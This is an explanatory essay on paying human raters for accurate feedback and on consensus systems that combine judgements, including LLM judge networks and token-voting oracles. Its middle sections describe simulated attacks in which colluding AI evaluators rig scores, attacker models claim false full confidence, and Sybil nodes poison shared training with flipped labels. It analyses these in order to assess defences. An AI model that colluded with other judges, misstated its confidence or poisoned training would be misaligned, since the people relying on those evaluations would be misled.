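| What a lazy rater does | How often that is right | Checks needed, $25 bonus | Checks needed, $100 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Picks the longer answer | 60% | 50% | 13% |
| Copies a chatbot | 75% | Impossible | 50% |
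| Copies a better chatbot | 80% or more | Impossible | Impossible |

A larger bonus reduces the number of checks needed without raising the average payment, which is $6.67 per label for a careful rater in both columns of the first row. But it makes pay depend more on chance. Errors by the trusted evaluator raise the required rate of checking. In the last row, no bonus helps, because copying is at least as accurate as working. Gao and colleagues accept that checks can't motivate anyone to work when a shortcut is as good as doing the work. A collector might still want independent human judgement in that case, but accuracy bonuses won't produce it.

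Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale required. Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction for the unchecked labels requires at least as many checks as paying a flat rate for them, under every peer-prediction rule they knew of. Peer prediction gives an extra reward to raters who take the same shortcut, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

In the example, suppose Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays $14 a point for unchecked labels and the shortcut is unrelated to quality. With a $100 bonus, the collector has to check 20% of labels before raters are better off all working than all sharing the shortcut, and 26% before a single rater gains by working while the others keep using it. Under flat pay, checking 8% is enough to make working worthwhile for each rater, whatever the others do.

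The theorem counts only checks and treats rewards as free. That is true of marks in a class but not of wages, so the theorem doesn't show which method is cheaper for a company. Some of the same researchers had used flat marks plus checks by teaching assistants in a large course for three years, and reported that it worked well. *Spot Check Equivalence*, a measure from a 2024 paper on comparing such mechanisms, expresses the value of peer prediction as a checking rate. That rate is low when everyone makes little effort, because a rater's score then depends on comparisons with noise.

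Gold questions can check raters' work against answers known in advance. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a bonus that depends on a test of $n$ labels. When raters adjust their effort to the test, the test improves only at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, instead of exponentially as in ordinary statistics, so the first few checks provide much of the benefit. The questions need nearly certain answers and a format that raters can't tell from normal tasks. In experiments with paid raters, such questions revealed the raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which ask people to follow an odd instruction.

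Some feedback can be checked later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* adjusts raters' influence according to their accuracy, and relies on sources such as California's nearly 40,000 road sensors to confirm reports about traffic. No similar source will confirm that one condolence message was kinder than another.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Paying people for agreement also lets outsiders buy the result cheaply. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that Andrew Miller devised against SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote on a fact and earn a reward $P$ for siding with the majority. The attacker promises $P$ plus a small extra amount $\epsilon$ to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

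With $P$ at $1 and $\epsilon$ at one cent, each voter faces these payments:

| | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | $1.00 | $0 |
| Vote for the falsehood | $1.01 | $1.00 |

Voting for the falsehood pays more in both columns, so a voter should do it even if certain that the attack will fail. If everybody reasons this way, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. With 11 voters, the attacker would owe at most $5.05, split among five voters on the losing side. Voters must believe the promise, though, for example because an automatic contract holds the money.

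Buterin applies the same argument to Bitcoin, where a miner at the time earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the winning branch and nothing for one on the losing branch. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who mined on the attacker's branch if that branch lost. He noted that proof of work had survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that attackers can't count on success. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* shows that bribing many small miners can cost less than an earlier bound implied, because each miner barely affects whether the attack succeeds and other people bear most of the damage.

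One defence is to make voters put down a deposit, which the losing side forfeits when the vote is close. A bribe then has to exceed the deposit as well as the reward. This could work for people who hold a cryptocurrency, but few raters would stake $100 on their opinion of two chatbot replies. Voters could also try to split their votes so that the truth narrowly wins and nearly half of them collect the bribe, but each voter assigned to the truth would still earn more by switching to the falsehood.

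Raters paid for matching the majority would face the same temptation. They would be harder to bribe, since labels are private and raters normally don't learn which answer won. The briber would have to rely on screenshots or on someone inside the contractor. Flat pay without checks isn't much safer. The attacker would at least have to pay the bribe, but a rater with nothing to lose might sell a label for a cent.

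Spot checks make a bribe considerably more expensive. With a $100 bonus and checks on 8% of labels, a rater who does the work and then reports the opposite of what they found gives up about $5 on average. The attacker must cover that loss for every label, whether or not the false answer wins, because the rater's pay no longer depends on how other raters vote.

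## How have systems that borrow these protocols performed?

Several research groups and companies have applied Byzantine fault tolerance or proof of work to judgements of quality. In most of these systems, the judges are AI models and the attacks were simulated. The main exceptions are Kleros and UMA, blockchain systems in which people vote to settle real disputes. None of these systems collects labels for RLHF, but all combine judgements from participants who may be lying.

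### Four systems with AI judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, in which some models answer a question and others score the answers. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that pay strangers to run chatbots, where small scoring models set the payment for each answer. In *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025), models answer questions and rank one another's answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each model scores the other models' answers, discards some of the worst and revises its own.

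Tian and colleagues work at DGrid AI, and Larin and colleagues tested the protocol of their own employer, Fortytwo. Both groups therefore have a commercial interest in good results.

| System | Attack | Faulty judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs | Colluders give one bad answer full marks and every other answer zero | 6 of 14, then 7 of 15 | On one question, a correct answer won against six colluders and the bad answer won with seven |
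| Proof of Quality | Colluders lower every score, or raise every score | 4 of 5 | Pay for answers fell by 52–57%, or rose by 39–45% |
| Fortytwo | Random or hostile rankings | Up to 30% | Accuracy stayed above 70%, compared with about 86% without the attack |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Answers from a weak model, with a false claim of complete confidence | 3 of 7 | Honest models' accuracy fell from 100% to 93% |

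### How many faulty judges did they withstand?

In the DecentLLMs test, eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, scored ten answers on five criteria. DecentLLMs combined the evaluators' scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all of them. The bad answer won when a seventh colluding evaluator joined, even though honest evaluators still outnumbered colluders eight to seven. Because scores only run from 0 to 100, even the limited shift that a median allows can be enough to change which answer wins.

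The choice of median seems to have mattered. Jo and Park printed the honest evaluators' total scores for this example. With seven colluders, an ordinary median of the totals would have given 66 points to each of the two best answers, both correct, and 39 to the bad one. The geometric median considers all five criteria together, and every evaluator pulls on it with equal force. When honest evaluators disagree about the criteria, their pulls partly cancel out, while the colluders all pull towards the same point. Lee and colleagues also call DecentLLMs brittle when scores vary widely.

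Tian and colleagues drew three of their five scorers for each simulated job. With four of the five faulty, at least two of any three are faulty, so taking the median can't help. Under the score-lowering attack, pay fell by 57% with the median and by 52% with a plain average. Even if only two of the five were faulty, they would be the majority on 30% of jobs.

Tian and colleagues also tried weighting scorers by trust, but this did no better than the plain average. Their rule raises a scorer's trust whenever its score is within five points of the group's, on a ten-point scale. One honest scorer tended to give worse answers higher scores, but it differed from the group by only 2.1 points on average, so it would usually have gained trust. They acknowledge that the weights tend to rise to the maximum, and suggest adding occasional tasks with stronger supervision, much like gold questions.

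Larin and colleagues state that Fortytwo's reputation weights let it exceed the classical limit of one-third faulty nodes. They report usable accuracy with at most 30% of nodes faulty, which is below that limit. The comparison is also doubtful because the classical limit concerns whether nodes can reach agreement, while Larin and colleagues measured how often the chosen answer was right.

### Did the attacks really test the defences?

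Lee and colleagues compared Self-Anchored Consensus with an earlier method, CP-WBFT, which relies on each model's stated confidence. The attackers in their comparison always claimed complete confidence, which exploited CP-WBFT's main weakness. The attack didn't exploit any weakness in Self-Anchored Consensus, which doesn't use stated confidence.

In the hardest test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three attackers worked on problems from a mathematics competition. The average accuracy of all seven fell by 3.8 percentage points with Self-Anchored Consensus and by 51.4 with CP-WBFT. Discussion lowered the honest copies' accuracy from 100% to 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and to 10% with CP-WBFT.

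Discussion was more useful when the honest models had something to learn. On the MATH-500 benchmark, with one attacker among seven small models, average accuracy rose by 5.4 to 6.5 points. This takes a lot of computation, since seven models need 91 calls for six rounds of discussion. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attacker. One that wrote a persuasive but false proof might do more damage, because each model decides for itself which answers look right.

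Fortytwo's most prominent robustness figure is a drop in accuracy of only 0.12 points when Larin and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into questions, such as a remark about a cat on the roof. All the judges in that test were honest, so it doesn't show how well the system resists dishonest ones.

Fortytwo's defence against collusion could also penalise honest judges. It reduces the weight of a pair of nodes if one ranks the other's answers in the top half too often, typically in more than about 62% of rounds when there are 35 nodes. But a node that gives good answers should rank in the top half most of the time. If an honest judge put it there in 90% of rounds, the formula would cut the pair's weight to about 6%, even at the mildest typical setting. Larin and colleagues used simulations to argue that fake identities would be unprofitable, but didn't report a test against real attackers.

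### Did the highest-scoring answer turn out to be right?

The clearest evidence comes from Fortytwo. On 198 graduate-level science questions with known answers, its ranking method was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. The method took about 40 times as much computation as a single model's answer. In the same comparison, Grok 4 scored 87.7% on its own.

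DecentLLMs was right on 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park estimated scores of 64 and 50 for two rival voting methods without running them, by assuming that one would accept an answer about a third of the way down the ranking and the other an answer about halfway down. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the top-ranked answer is right more often than a lower-ranked one. The evaluators also made serious mistakes. In the example with the colluders, they gave a wrong answer 83 points and a correct one 56, although only one of the nine evaluators was faulty at that stage.

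Tian and colleagues measured quality by how many words an output shared with a reference answer. Across 2,000 outputs, the average of the five scores correlated with this measure at 0.58, and the median at 0.75. Most of the gain probably came from reducing the influence of the scorer that tended to prefer worse answers, whose correlation was −0.49. The best single scorer, at 0.754, did slightly better than the median.

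These correlations probably overstate how well the system would work in practice, because the scorers could see reference answers, which a live network wouldn't have for new questions. For the attacks, Tian and colleagues report changes in pay, which don't show whether the network could still distinguish good answers from bad ones. In live use, the scorers' own pay would also depend on agreeing with the group, which would tempt them in the same ways as output agreement.

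### Proof of work in shared training

*Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, by Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, describes SyDeLP, a system in which many computers train a shared model on private data and send in updates. Each update needs a proof of work. A filter called Multi-Krum, which extends the Krum rule, then discards updates that look too different from the rest. Proof of work increases the computation needed to use fake identities, but it does not check whether an update is right.

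SyDeLP makes puzzles easier for nodes whose updates pass the filter. After $\Phi$ more accepted updates than rejected ones, the difficulty is its starting level multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi},$$

where $T$ is the number of training rounds and $\alpha$ controls how generous the discount is. With 100 rounds and $\alpha = 2$, a node that always passes has a puzzle about 37% as hard by the last round. A patient attacker can earn the discount too, by sending honest updates at first and using the savings to add identities. Mosqueda González and colleagues prove that somebody who can initially afford $P$ identities can build up to at most $\alpha P$. In this example, an attacker who starts with 20 could end with 40.

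The experiment simulated 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious, that trained a filter for spam text messages. Under most attacks, SyDeLP performed about as well as the system did without any. But every defence failed when malicious nodes trained separate models on flipped labels, with spam marked as legitimate and legitimate messages marked as spam. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the filter identifies spam, was close to zero, even though the filter's settings allowed for 40 malicious nodes.

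Flipped labels are also the closest of the tested attacks to dishonest human feedback. Mosqueda González and colleagues suspect that comparing updates for similarity can't detect flipped labels when there are only two possible labels. The researchers fixed the number of malicious nodes at 33, so the experiment tested the filter but not whether puzzles keep fake identities out. They left the patient attacker and the blockchain itself for future work.

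### People who vote with tokens

Kleros pays people to act as jurors in disputes over matters such as online payments and insurance. *Accord*, a 2026 proposal for a rival system, explains how Kleros works. Would-be jurors deposit tokens, and their chance of selection is proportional to the deposit. Jurors vote secretly, then reveal their votes, and the most popular answer wins. Those who chose it receive fees and the deposits of those who didn't. After each appeal, the new panel has twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of three grows to seven and then 15. As *Accord* points out, this makes bribery much more expensive.

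A Kleros juror's chance of selection depends on their total deposit, so buying tokens can raise it but opening extra accounts can't. The table shows how often one token holder would control most of a panel if Kleros drew each seat independently.

| Jurors on the panel | Holder has 25% of the deposits | Holder has 60% of the deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 65% |
| 7 | 7% | 71% |
| 15 | 2% | 79% |

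Appeals in Kleros protect against someone who holds a large minority of the tokens, but they help someone who holds a majority. As a last resort against a majority holder, users can split off into a new version of the system.

Kleros has been in use since 2019 and had settled more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). This suggests demand for the system but doesn't show that its rulings are accurate. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied how often Kleros jurors were wrong, so the claim that they converged on the truth was still conjecture.

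UMA, which settles bets on real events for the website Polymarket, gives large holders more direct power because each token counts as a vote. As *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the proposal stands. Otherwise token holders vote, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. Since the vote decides what is correct, this rewards voting for whichever outcome wins.

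*SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes. The 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a result.

### A contested vote about Ukraine

In March 2025, Polymarket users had about $7 million at stake on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. ForkLog relayed a report that one token holder had cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the votes, through three accounts. Web3 Is Going Just Great reported that the market settled as "yes" although the two countries had reached no agreement. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what its users expected, but refused refunds.

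The holder of the three accounts had a quarter of the votes, which wasn't enough to win alone. If "yes" needed 65%, the threshold implied by *SoK*, it also needed just over half of the remaining votes. Some of those voters may have sincerely thought "yes" was right, and others may have expected it to win. *SoK* suggests that voters might be afraid to support the truth once a large holder visibly backs a false answer. Identity checks wouldn't have solved this problem, because the holder's influence came from the tokens, and a single verified account would have had the same 25%.

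Other disputes are about what a question means. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a June 2026 dispute among traders over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. The same problem arises when raters interpret "helpful" differently, and a larger or more honest jury would not remove it.

A market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026 had a more definite source to check. Strategy's official filing showed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, but Strategy didn't publish the filing until June 1. The market settled as "no". Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that some token holders defended this result because the announcement came after the deadline. Two traders sued Polymarket in July, claiming that the market's own rules named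 the filing as the source for settling it, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*.

### Why few disputes don't prove accuracy

Contested votes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) counted 64 disputes and 27,378 proposals in one group of Polymarket markets in November 2025, or about one dispute for every 430 proposals. Among the 27,102 proposals it could check, the final result matched the first proposal in 99.9% of cases and differed in about 28.

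This figure compares the system's first answer with its last, not with independent evidence. The Strategy market would count as a match because its first proposal and final answer were both "no". The Ukraine market would too, if its first proposal was "yes", as Web3 Is Going Just Great's account suggests. Most questions probably have obvious answers, such as who won a game, and the figure is what one would expect if proposers usually got them right. But to estimate the error rate, someone independent of UMA would have to check a random sample of settled markets, including undisputed ones, against outside sources.
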